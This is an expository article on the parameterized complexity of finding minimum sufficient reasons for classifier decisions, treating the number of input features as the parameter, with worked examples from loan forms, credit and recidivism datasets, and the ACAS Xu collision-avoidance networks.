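# The number of input features as a parameter in the complexity of explaining classifier decisions

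## Explaining one decision, and what it means for a number to be a parameter

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example loan applications into approved and refused. One way to explain a single decision is to list a few facts about the input that are enough to determine it. For example, an applicant's income and debts might guarantee a refusal, whatever else the form contains. People generally want the shortest such list, because a list of every fact on the form would also determine the decision, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. The time a computer needs to find the shortest list depends on the kind of classifier and the number of facts to choose from.

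In the technical literature, such a fact is called the value of a feature. A feature is one coordinate of an input's description, such as a form field, a pixel, a word, or a named concept like "has stripes". The same photograph can be described in pixels or in concepts, so whoever asks for an explanation first has to choose a feature vocabulary, the list of features used to describe inputs. The letter n stands for the number of features in that list, and q for the number of values a feature can take. Most of the theory sets q = 2, so an input is a string of n zeros and ones, and a classifier with two classes is a function from such strings to 0 or 1. The input whose decision needs explaining is called the instance.

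### Sufficient reasons

If we fix some of the features at their values in the instance and let the others vary freely, we get a set of inputs called the completions of that choice. If the classifier makes the same decision on every completion, the fixed features form a sufficient reason for the decision. A sufficient reason is also commonly called an abductive explanation, as in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025). The set of all n features is always a sufficient reason.

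For example, the classifier f = a AND (b OR c) has three yes-or-no features, and its decision at the instance (1,1,1) is 1. Holding a and b at 1 leaves two completions, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and f is 1 on both, so {a,b} is a sufficient reason. By symmetry, {a,c} is too. Feature a alone is not sufficient, because f is 0 at (1,0,0), and neither is {b,c}, because f is 0 at (0,1,1).

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, a 2026 paper on explaining groups of decision trees, gives a medical example with the same structure. A patient, Susan, is 55 or over, has blood type A and is overweight, and a classifier answers yes. Her age and blood type suffice for that answer, as do her age and weight. The paper also notes that the answer would have been yes with blood type B. A plain sufficient reason omits this because it includes only the values Susan actually has.

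A sufficient reason can be short in two senses. It is subset-minimal if dropping any feature from it loses the guarantee, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. For f at (1,1,1), {a,b} and {a,c} are both subset-minimal and minimum. The two properties differ for the four-feature function g = a AND (b OR (c AND d)) at the instance (1,1,1,1). The set {a,b} is a minimum sufficient reason. The set {a,c,d} is subset-minimal, because dropping any one of its members allows a completion on which g is 0, but it is not minimum, because it has one more feature than {a,b}.

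A single pass over the features is enough to find a subset-minimal reason. The pass starts with all n features and drops each one whose removal leaves a sufficient reason. This takes n sufficiency checks, each of which decides whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason always gives another sufficient reason, so a feature that could not be dropped from a larger set cannot be dropped later from a smaller one. The result depends on the order in which the pass tries the features. For g, a pass that tries b first drops it and ends at {a,c,d}, while a pass that starts with d ends at {a,b}.

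The method depends on the word "every" in the definition. Suppose someone asks only for a set of features that preserves the decision on most completions. With the classifier b OR (NOT a) at the instance (1,1), three of the four possible inputs get the decision 1, but once a is held at 1, only half of the remaining inputs do. Adding a feature can therefore weaken the guarantee, and the single pass no longer works. So loosening the guarantee does not always make explanations easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that, for decision trees, subset-minimal reasons take polynomial time to find in the strict version but are NP-hard to find in the probabilistic one.

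### Why the minimum is hard to find

Finding a minimum sufficient reason means searching over sets of features and, for each candidate set, checking whether every completion of it keeps the decision. If features have two values and a set contains k of the n features, it has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ completions. The number of candidate sets can also be exponential in n, for example when k is half of n.

A clever algorithm can avoid more of this work for some classifiers than for others. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how much for three standard kinds. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree tests one feature after another along a branch until it reaches a leaf that gives the decision. A multilayer perceptron is a plain neural network with several layers of units,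 each of which computes a weighted sum.

| Classifier | One sufficiency check | Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can verify in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has such a certificate.

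Both questions are easy for perceptrons. The function f above is a perceptron with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3. Holding a at 1 suffices if the total still reaches 3 when each free feature takes the value that pulls the total away from the decision. Here that means b = c = 0, which gives a total of 2, so a alone is not enough. The best features to hold are those with the strongest pull towards the decision, so the next set to try is a and b. Its worst total is 3, which meets the threshold. Holding a and b is therefore a minimum sufficient reason, found with two additions and no search through sets of features.

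In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason. One discards the branches that contradict the fixed values and sees whether all remaining leaves carry the same decision. Finding a smallest such set is hard, which Barceló and colleagues proved using a known NP-complete problem about graphs. Given a network of points and one-way arrows without cycles, the problem is to find at most k points such that every other point has an arrow coming from one of them. Their construction turns the graph into a tree with one feature per point and takes the instance in which every feature is 1. The tree goes through the points in a fixed order until it meets one whose feature is 0, then tests whether any point with an arrow into it has the value 1. If so, the decision is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A set of features is a sufficient reason in this tree exactly when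 the corresponding points solve the graph problem, so a fast method for finding minimum sufficient reasons would also solve the graph problem fast. This result is in tension with the common view that anyone can read a decision tree.

With neural networks, even the inner question is hard. A unit that outputs max(0, 1 − x) behaves as a NOT gate, and a similar unit behaves as an AND gate, so a network can simulate any logical circuit. Confirming that a network never changes its decision is therefore as hard as confirming that a logical formula is never false. A single completion that changes the decision refutes a proposed reason, but nobody knows a short certificate that would confirm one in general. Finding the best set adds a search on top of this check, which puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP for a computer with instant answers to other NP problems. The problem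 is already this hard for networks with only a handful of layers.

These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some trees and some networks, provided the complexity classes really differ, as nearly everyone believes. They don't show how hard it is to explain the decisions of trees and networks used in practice. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work and suggest looking for parameters that describe the difficulty more precisely.

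### Parameters

Parameterized complexity theory, founded largely by Rod Downey and Michael Fellows in the 1990s, does this by expressing running time as a function of two numbers instead of one. The first, N, is the size of the whole input, which for an explanation problem means the written-out classifier and the instance. The second, the parameter p, is another quantity that may be small even when N is large.

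Two graph problems show why the second number matters. The vertex cover problem is to find p points that touch every line of a graph, and the clique problem is to find p points that all have lines to each other. Both are NP-complete, but an algorithm can solve vertex cover in about 2ᵖ × N steps, while the obvious method for clique, trying every group of p points, takes about Nᵖ steps.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) × Nᶜ, where N is the size of the input, p is the parameter, c is a constant and f is any computable function. The running time may grow explosively with p, but the exponent of N stays fixed. A problem is in XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed value of the parameter, with an exponent that may grow with the parameter. Every FPT problem is in XP, but the difference in running time can be enormous in practice.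 Suppose the parameter is the number of features, n, with n = 10 and N = 1,000,000. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ × N steps would finish in about a second at a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes Nⁿ steps would take 10⁶⁰ steps, or 10⁵¹ seconds at the same speed, which is far longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds).

To show that a problem is probably not FPT, researchers prove it W[1]-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a clique of size p with p as the parameter. W[2], W[3] and so on are higher levels of the same scale. The evidence that W[1]-hard problems are not FPT is indirect, and part of it was recently lost. Until October 2026, many researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve the logical puzzle 3-SAT. It implied that trying all groups of size p is essentially the best way to find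 a clique. OpenAI then proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, and that the new algorithm does not carry over to NP problems in general.

The remaining evidence that W[1]-hard problems are not FPT is mainly the long failure to find faster algorithms. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) illustrates the clique problem with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, and notes that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. Researchers still treat W[1]-hardness as a sign that no FPT algorithm will be found. For instance, *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026), which already takes the 3-SAT result into account, uses W[1]-hardness to mark the limit of a new algorithm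 for logical formulas. A proof that W[1]-hard problems are not FPT would also prove that P differs from NP, so certainty is unlikely soon.

Whoever analyses a problem chooses the parameter, the quantity in which the running time may grow exponentially, and the same problem can be FPT for one choice and W[1]-hard for another. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the size k of the explanation is a disappointing parameter, even though people want short explanations. For a single decision tree, finding a minimum sufficient reason with k as the parameter is in XP but W[1]-hard. Trying all sets of k features is feasible only for small k. With 1,000 features, there are about 166 million sets of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. For a large group of trees that decides by majority vote, the problem is hard even when k is a small constant, because checking whether a single set of features is sufficient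 is already hard. If the parameter is instead the number of trees plus the size of the largest one, the problem is FPT.

Tractability is easiest to obtain when the parameter is the number of features n. As long as q is fixed and the classifier computes each decision in polynomial time, trying every set of features and every completion takes time exponential only in n, so the problem is FPT in n for both trees and neural networks. This generality is also a reason for some caution, because the argument uses nothing about how the classifier works and the result is useful only when n is small. With N still at a million, 2ⁿ × N steps take about twelve days for n = 30 and some 36,000 years for n = 50. A colour photograph of modest size has more than 100,000 pixel values, which is far too many for this method even on a faster computer.

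A different feature vocabulary might reduce n, since n counts the features in a description and the same photograph could be described with thirty concepts. But an explanation in concepts is different from one in pixels, and someone has to compute the concepts from the pixels. For each of the eight classifiers in the following cases, we need to know how large n is, how much computation one sufficiency check takes, and what a person learns from the explanation.

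## A loan classifier with twenty yes-or-no features

Suppose a lender's application form has twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has a permanent job, owns a home, has a guarantor or missed a payment in the past year. A classifier uses the answers to approve or refuse the loan. It may be a decision tree, a neural network or a hand-written list of rules, as long as it computes each decision in polynomial time. With n = 20 and q = 2, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form, few enough for a computer to try them all.

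A refused applicant might learn that a missed payment and the lack of a guarantor form a minimum sufficient reason for the refusal, so no change to the other eighteen answers would have helped.

### Trying every set against every completion

The most direct way to find such a reason is to evaluate the classifier on every completion of every set of features. In each evaluation, a feature is in one of three states: held at its value in the instance, free and equal to 0, or free and equal to 1. The method therefore takes 3ⁿ evaluations for n features, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20.

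Most of this work is repetition, because the same form is a completion of many different sets. A form that differs from the applicant's on d answers comes up 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ times.

### Evaluating each input once

A better method evaluates the classifier once on each of the 2ⁿ inputs and stores the results in a table. An input's flipped features are those on which it differs from the instance. Because every feature is yes-or-no, each set of features is the flipped set of exactly one input, so the table has one row per set. The row holds a 1 if the decision on that input differs from the decision on the instance, and a 0 otherwise.

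Now suppose we hold some features fixed and leave the others free. The completions are the inputs whose flipped features are all free. So the held features are a sufficient reason exactly when no subset of the free features has a 1 in its row.

The method adds up the 1s one feature at a time. In the pass for feature a, it goes through every row whose set contains a and adds to it the number from the row for the same set without a. It then does the same for each remaining feature. Each pass changes half of the rows, so all n passes take n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ additions. Looking up all the subsets separately for every set would take 3ⁿ steps.

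This works because, after any number of passes, the number in the row for a set T counts the original 1s in the rows for T and for every subset formed by removing from T only features whose passes are finished. Before the first pass, this is the entry for T. The pass for a feature i in T adds the counts for the subsets that lack i, and the rows it reads from don't change during that pass. After the last pass, the number covers every subset of T, so it is the number of completions that change the decision when the features in T are free.

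Computer scientists usually call this procedure the fast zeta transform. *Fourier meets Möbius*, a paper on faster algorithms for functions defined on sets, describes it as classical and calls it the fast Möbius transform.

The table below shows the method applied to f = a AND (b OR c) at the instance (1,1,1). The "Start" column shows where the decision changes, and the next three columns show the numbers after each pass.

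| Free features | Input (a,b,c) | f | Start | After a | After b | After c | Held features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, b, c |
| a | (0,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | b, c |
| b | (1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, c |
| c | (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, b |
| a, b | (0,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | c |
| a, c | (0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | b |
| b, c | (1,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a |
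| a, b, c | (0,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | none |

The rows that end at 0 give the sufficient reasons {a,b,c}, {a,c} and {a,b}. The two smaller sets are the minimum sufficient reasons. Finding them this way took 8 evaluations and 12 additions, while the direct method would have taken 27 evaluations.

The final column also shows that with only a held, one of the four completions changes the decision, so a preserves it in three cases out of four. The same table can therefore be used to find the smallest set of features that preserves the decision on, say, 95% of completions, even though the single pass over the features fails for that looser kind of reason. The "Start" column also gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, which here is a change to a alone. Ordyniak and colleagues call such a set of changes a contrastive explanation, and it may be more useful to a refused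 applicant than a set of features that preserves the decision.

If one evaluation takes t steps, the whole method takes about 2ⁿ × (t + n) steps. This includes a final scan of the table for the smallest sufficient reason. Since t is polynomial in the input size N, the running time has the form f(n) × Nᶜ. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore FPT in n for every classifier that computes its decisions in polynomial time.

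When n is large, the difficulty of finding a reason depends heavily on the type of classifier. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the decision. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding even a subset-minimal reason is coNP-hard for decision lists whose rules have at most three conditions each, while for a single decision tree it takes polynomial time. With twenty features, though, the table method needs about a million evaluations for either classifier.

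The lender can also reuse the decisions for later applicants. For each new applicant, it only has to compare the stored decisions with that applicant's decision and repeat the additions, about ten million for n = 20.

Some combinations of answers are impossible, such as an applicant who has never borrowed money but missed a loan payment last year. These forms still count as completions under the definition of a sufficient reason, so a single approval on one of them can rule out an explanation that holds for every possible form. If the lender knows which forms are impossible, it can enter 0 in their rows and proceed as before. The minimum reason then stays the same length or gets shorter.

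### Running times

A small classifier might need about a thousand elementary steps per decision, so a computer that performs a billion steps a second could evaluate it about a million times a second. At that speed, the evaluations take the following times.

| n | Each input once (2ⁿ) | Every set against every completion (3ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 18 minutes | 6.5 years |
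| 40 | 13 days | 385,000 years |
| 60 | 36,500 years | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ years |

The additions are simpler and faster than the evaluations. For n = 40, there are about 22 trillion additions, which would take roughly six hours at a billion per second.

Memory becomes a problem at about the same point as time. Recording only which sets are sufficient takes one bit per row, or 134 megabytes for n = 30, 137 gigabytes for n = 40, and 144 million gigabytes for n = 60. More hardware doesn't extend the range much, because a thousand computers can handle only about ten more features than one.

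If each feature can take q values, the table of decisions has qⁿ rows, and the classifier must be evaluated once for each. The number of sets to choose from is still 2ⁿ, so the additions take about as long as before. Twenty features with ten values each give 10²⁰ rows, which would take about three million years to evaluate. The theorem therefore requires q to be bounded by a constant or included in the parameter. Words in a text can take tens of thousands of values, and real-valued measurements can take infinitely many, so both need other methods.

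### Why the exponential is hard to avoid

An algorithm that learns about the classifier only by evaluating it needs at least 2ⁿ evaluations in the worst case. Suppose it has evaluated all inputs but one, and the classifier refused every one of them. The empty set is a sufficient reason for refusal exactly when the classifier refuses every input, so the algorithm has to evaluate the last one too.

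An algorithm that can also read the classifier's code has more information. Suppose the lender's rule approves an applicant who meets every requirement on a checklist, and each requirement lists alternatives, such as "has a permanent job or has a guarantor". In logic, this rule is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), and each requirement is a clause. Deciding whether some input satisfies all the clauses is the satisfiability problem (SAT).

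We can easily construct an applicant who fails any such checklist by choosing one requirement and giving the wrong answer to each of its alternatives. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this applicant's refusal exactly when the checklist refuses everyone, which means that the formula is unsatisfiable. Any algorithm that finds minimum sufficient reasons therefore also solves SAT, with the same n and in about the same time. A single sufficiency check is already this hard, even without a search through sets of features.

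This argument can no longer use the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which would have been its next step until October 2026. SETH was the hypothesis that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k such that no algorithm solves SAT with clauses of length at most k in 2^((1−ε)n) time. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis also refuted SETH. Computational Complexity reports that the new algorithm works for every fixed k, in time that grows like 2^(n log log n / √log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic independently found such an algorithm for clauses of length three. Its paper *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered the core of the algorithm without human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an 18-page elementary proof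 of the refutation.

A lower bound is still possible if the clauses can have any length. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) discusses a hypothesis from Cygan and colleagues that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT with n variables and m clauses in 2^((1−ε)n) time multiplied by a polynomial in m. If this hypothesis, which remains open, is true, then no algorithm for general classifiers finds minimum sufficient reasons in (2−ε)ⁿ time multiplied by a polynomial in N, so none improves on the table method's base of 2.

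This hypothesis assumes less than SETH, because a fast algorithm for clauses of any length would also be fast for every fixed length. The new algorithms do not refute it because they first have to break each long clause into clauses of length three, which introduces extra variables. Their running time is then about 2 to the power of L / √log L, where L is the total length of the formula, again up to a constant factor in the exponent. A checklist with twenty features and a hundred requirements of eight alternatives each has L = 800, so trying all 2²⁰ forms is much faster.

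The satisfiability hypothesis, an older conjecture inspired by Stearns and Hunt's 1990 work, gives a weaker but broader bound. It says that no algorithm solves SAT in time 2 to the power of L^(1−ε) for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, where L is now the formula's length in bits. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new algorithms don't refute it because they don't reduce the exponent by a fixed power. Since a formula has no more variables than bits, the hypothesis implies that no algorithm finds minimum sufficient reasons in time 2 to the power of n^0.99, even with an extra polynomial factor in N. Only a modest saving in the exponent might still be possible.

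None of this changes the running times in the table above. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Shrinking a large model over few features

A neural network with a million weights but only twenty yes-or-no inputs must be highly redundant, because a table of 2²⁰ decisions completely describes its behaviour. This suggests the alternative of shrinking the model before explaining its decisions.

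The formal version of this idea is a kernel, a polynomial-time procedure that replaces any instance of a problem with an equivalent instance whose size is bounded by a function of the parameter. Every FPT problem has one. In our case, if N is larger than 2ⁿ, the table method solves the problem in time polynomial in N. If N is at most 2ⁿ, the instance is already small enough, so the procedure leaves it unchanged.

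A kernel of size 2ⁿ is not much help, though. A polynomial kernel, whose size is at most a fixed power of n, would be more useful. With an exponent of 3, for example, the size for n = 20 would be about 8,000 instead of a million.

Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam proved in 2008 that SAT has no polynomial kernel in the number of variables unless NP is contained in coNP/poly, a version of coNP in which the computer gets a short hint that depends only on the length of the input. Most complexity theorists think this containment is very unlikely, because it would collapse much of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problem classes. The checklist construction keeps n the same, so the result carries over to minimum sufficient reasons.

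A bank therefore can't rely on a fast procedure that turns every large model over twenty features into a small equivalent problem. Some models may still shrink a lot. For example, if every requirement in a checklist has exactly three alternatives, only 9,120 different requirements are possible over twenty features, so a longer checklist must contain duplicates that the bank can delete. Clause length matters here for much the same reason as it did for SETH.

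### The number of features in the research literature

Researchers who study the parameterized complexity of explanations have paid little attention to n. Ordyniak and colleagues consider 2,304 combinations of explanation problems, model types and parameters. Their main table of parameters includes the number of models in a group, the size of the largest model, the number and length of its rules, and the size of the explanation. The table omits n, even though all their features are binary and exhaustive search would settle every case in which n is a parameter.

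Their result that explaining a group of trees is FPT in the number of trees plus the size of the largest one also follows from exhaustive search, because a tree can't test more features than it has nodes. But their proof gives a stronger result, because it replaces a tree's size with the number of leaves that carry the tree's rarer decision. For example, a tree that refuses only applicants who answer no to all of 200 questions has 200 features, far too many for exhaustive search, but only one refusing leaf, so their algorithm can handle it.

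The number of features has a different role when nobody can inspect or query the classifier. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider study this case in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (2023), where only a list of classified examples is available. For a refused loan applicant, they look for a small set of features, called an anchor, such that nobody on the list with the same values for those features got a loan. The anchor might be income and age, for example. They may also require a minimum number of other refused applicants to share those values.

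Finding the smallest anchor is a version of the hitting set problem. Each approved applicant differs from the refused one on some set of features, and the anchor must contain at least one feature from every such set. Hitting set is W[2]-hard when parameterized by solution size, so the anchor problem is W[2]-hard in k, the size of the explanation. The problem is also in XP, because an algorithm can try all sets of at most k features.

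The problem becomes FPT if we add a second parameter, δ, the largest number of features on which any approved applicant differs from the refused one. The algorithm picks an approved applicant whom the current set doesn't rule out. The anchor must include a feature on which this applicant differs from the refused one, so the algorithm tries each such feature in turn. There are at most δ choices at each step and at most k steps, hence at most δᵏ branches. With δ = 6 and k = 4, that is 1,296 branches, however many features the form has. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider point out that differences between examples tend to be surprisingly small in real data.

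With n as the parameter, this version of the problem is easier than the one with a known classifier. There are 2ⁿ sets of features to try, and each can be checked by going through the list of examples. The number of values q doesn't matter, because the check only uses whether an example agrees with the applicant on a feature. But the explanation is weaker, because it only describes past decisions. The next applicant with the same income and age might get a loan.

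In *The Computational Complexity of Concise Hypersphere Classification*, Eiben, Ganian and colleagues (2023) mention the number of features as a parameter for finding a simple classifier, rather than for explaining a single decision. They look for a centre, which is a string of zeros and ones, and a distance such that every example of one class lies within that distance of the centre and every example of the other class lies outside it. This is NP-hard even if one class has only two examples. Yet they call it "easy to observe" that the problem is FPT in the number of features n, because there are at most 2ⁿ centres to try, and they mark this case as trivial in their table of results. They also call the parameter highly restrictive and object that it ignores how concise the explanation is.

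Both remarks are fair as mathematics, but for a short form, exhaustive search has a practical advantage over the more elaborate algorithms because the lender can replace a decision tree with a neural network and keep using the same method.

### Feature counts in credit and recidivism data

Whether a real dataset is small enough depends on how one describes its features. German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, has 20 features. Seven are numbers, such as age and the size of the loan, and 13 are categories, such as housing, which can be "own", "rent" or "free". Programmers often replace each category with one yes-or-no feature per value. The 13 categories have 54 values in total, so this gives 54 yes-or-no features, plus at least 7 more for the numbers.

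Suppose the classifier only uses whether each numeric feature is above or below some threshold. If the categories stay as they are, the table has about 4.4 billion rows, one for each combination of category values and results of the seven threshold tests. Evaluating them all takes 74 minutes at a million rows a second. If each category value becomes its own yes-or-no feature, there are 61 features in total, and the table's 2⁶¹ rows would take 73,000 years. Nearly all of the extra rows describe impossible applicants, such as one who both owns and rents the same home.

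Leaving out the impossible rows brings the number of evaluations back to 4.4 billion, but there are still 2⁶¹ sets of features to choose from, so this method can no longer find the shortest explanation. The yes-or-no features may give more informative explanations, because they can express reasons that the original features can't. For an applicant who rents, a reason in the original features can only include "rents", while a reason in yes-or-no features can include "does not own a home", which also applies to people who live rent-free.

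The credit-scoring company FICO released another common dataset, on home equity loans, for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning. It has 23 features, nearly all numeric. If each feature is split at one threshold, the table has 8.4 million rows and takes about 8 seconds to process. If each is split into four bands, the time rises to more than two years, and using a separate yes-or-no feature for each band would raise n to 92.

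Recidivism data can be much smaller. In a 2018 study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid predicted reoffending from seven features: age, sex, three counts of earlier offences, the current charge and whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour. With ten bands for age and for each of the three counts, and a hundred possible charges, the table would have four million rows and take four seconds. Encoding the same data as yes-or-no features, with one for each band and each charge, would give n = 142. Dressel and Farid also found that age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by courts. With only these two features, a person could check every possible sufficient reason by hand.

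## An aircraft controller with five real-valued inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, the system advises the drone to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. That was a lot of memory for certified flight hardware, so they trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used these networks to test an early method for proving facts about neural networks, and they have been a standard test case ever since.

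Each network has five real-valued inputs (n = 5): the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each (m = 50) and an output layer, so l = 7. The output layer gives a score to each of the five possible advisories, and the controller issues the one with the lowest score.

The full system has two more inputs, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, that select one of the 45 networks. An explanation of one network's decision therefore can't include the previous advisory, even though it may matter a lot. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the networks sometimes give "no conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away and slow, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. An explanation that covered both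 extra inputs would raise n to 7 and require checks across several networks.

### Checking one set of inputs

Five features have only 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so a search for a minimum sufficient reason has few candidates to check. The difficult part is checking whether a candidate is sufficient. Suppose the network advises a strong left turn, and the candidate consists of the distance and direction of the intruder. We have to hold these two inputs fixed, let the heading and both speeds vary over their whole ranges, and show that no combination gives another advisory a lower score than the strong left turn. There are infinitely many combinations, so we can't list the decisions in a table as we can for the loan classifier.

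Programs that prove such statements are called neural network verifiers. They exploit the simplicity of the network's neurons, which are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is on) and 0 otherwise (the neuron is off). Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but most are impossible or irrelevant to a given question. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it must, which in their tests was usually for only a small fraction of the neurons.

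Verifying the networks was still slow. Katz and colleagues tested ten safety properties, such as that a network never reports "no conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. One property took about five minutes per network on average, while others took 5, 28 and 50 hours for a single network. Five queries timed out, four of them for the same property. They also tested whether the advisory stays the same at all inputs within a distance δ of a given point, which is a sufficiency check for the empty set, restricted to nearby inputs. For one point, the check took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1.

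Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that each tool had 116 seconds per query for the same ten properties, which make 186 queries across the 45 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number of queries, with a total limit of six hours. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, first computes upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to answer the query, it splits the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter bounds for each.

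The set of all five inputs is always sufficient, so an exhaustive search for a minimum reason needs at most 31 checks. If each finished within 116 seconds, the search would take at most an hour. Some checks could take longer, though, since the competition's queries often restrict the inputs to a small part of their range.

### Published explanations of the advisories

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, computed explanations for all 45 networks. They picked three random inputs for each network and ran the single pass over the features, which here takes five sufficiency checks. To keep the checks manageable, they let the free inputs move at most 0.1 or 0.05 from their original values, on the networks' normalized scale. The explanations are therefore weaker than ordinary sufficient reasons, which cover every possible value of the free inputs.

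The table below counts the sizes listed in their appendix for the 135 inputs.

| Inputs in the explanation | Free inputs move up to 0.1 | Free inputs move up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 63 |
| 1 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 | 26 |
| 3 | 23 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

An explanation with no inputs means that the advisory is the same throughout the neighbourhood. This happened for 30 of the situations at the larger distance and 63 at the smaller one. An explanation with all five inputs means only that the network gives this advisory for this exact situation.

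At the larger distance, a single explanation took between 2 seconds and 4.6 hours. For 29 of the 135 inputs, at least one check reached the 80-minute time limit. When this happened, Huang and Marques-Silva kept the feature being checked, which is safe but may leave an unnecessary feature in the explanation.

One entry in the paper's tables can't be right. For the first input of the network N2_9, the explanation is empty at distance 0.1 but contains two inputs at distance 0.05, with no timeouts. If the advisory never changes within the larger distance, it can't change within the smaller one. The entry may be a misprint or the result of a numerical error in the verifier.

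### Linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions within which the same neurons are on, so the network is linear in each. For example, take a controller with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 3, that raises an alarm when

f(x, y) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, y − 1) − 1

is positive. The two neurons switch on at the lines x = 1 and y = 1, which cut the square of possible inputs into four regions:

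| | x below 1 | x above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **y above 1** | f = y − 2 | f = x + y − 3 |
| **y below 1** | f = −1 | f = x − 2 |

At the instance (3, 0), f is 1 and the controller raises an alarm. If we hold x at 3, only the two regions on the right remain. In the lower one f is 1, and in the upper one f equals y, which is at least 1 there. The alarm sounds for every y, so {x} is a sufficient reason. Holding y at 0 is not enough, because f is −1 when x is below 1.

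The same method works for any ReLU network. With n inputs and m neurons in each hidden layer, the first hidden layer divides the input space into at most about mⁿ regions. Within each region, the neurons of the second layer depend linearly on the inputs, so they divide the region into at most about mⁿ smaller ones, and each later hidden layer does the same. A network with l layers has l − 1 hidden layers, and therefore at most about m^((l−1)n) regions.

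*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer. For each region, it stores the inequalities that bound the region and the linear formula that the network computes inside it. Linear programming then finds the formula's largest value in each region in polynomial time. A sufficiency check can use this to look for a region where another advisory wins. Holding k of the n inputs fixed reduces the number of regions to about m^((l−1)(n−k)).

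For a fixed number of layers, finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore in XP with n as the parameter. There are 2ⁿ sets of features to check, and each check takes about m^((l−1)n) steps times a polynomial in the size of the network. This is much worse than the FPT result for yes-or-no features, because the number of neurons is now raised to a power that grows with n. For an ACAS Xu network, the bound is 50³⁰ regions, or about 10⁵¹. Verifiers succeed on these networks because they can rule out large groups of regions at once.

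### Why few inputs are not enough

An FPT algorithm would avoid having n in the exponent of m, but Froese and colleagues showed that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. They studied positivity, the question of whether some input makes a network's single output f positive. They proved that positivity is W[l−1]-hard for networks with l layers when the parameter is the number of inputs, so it is already W[1]-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

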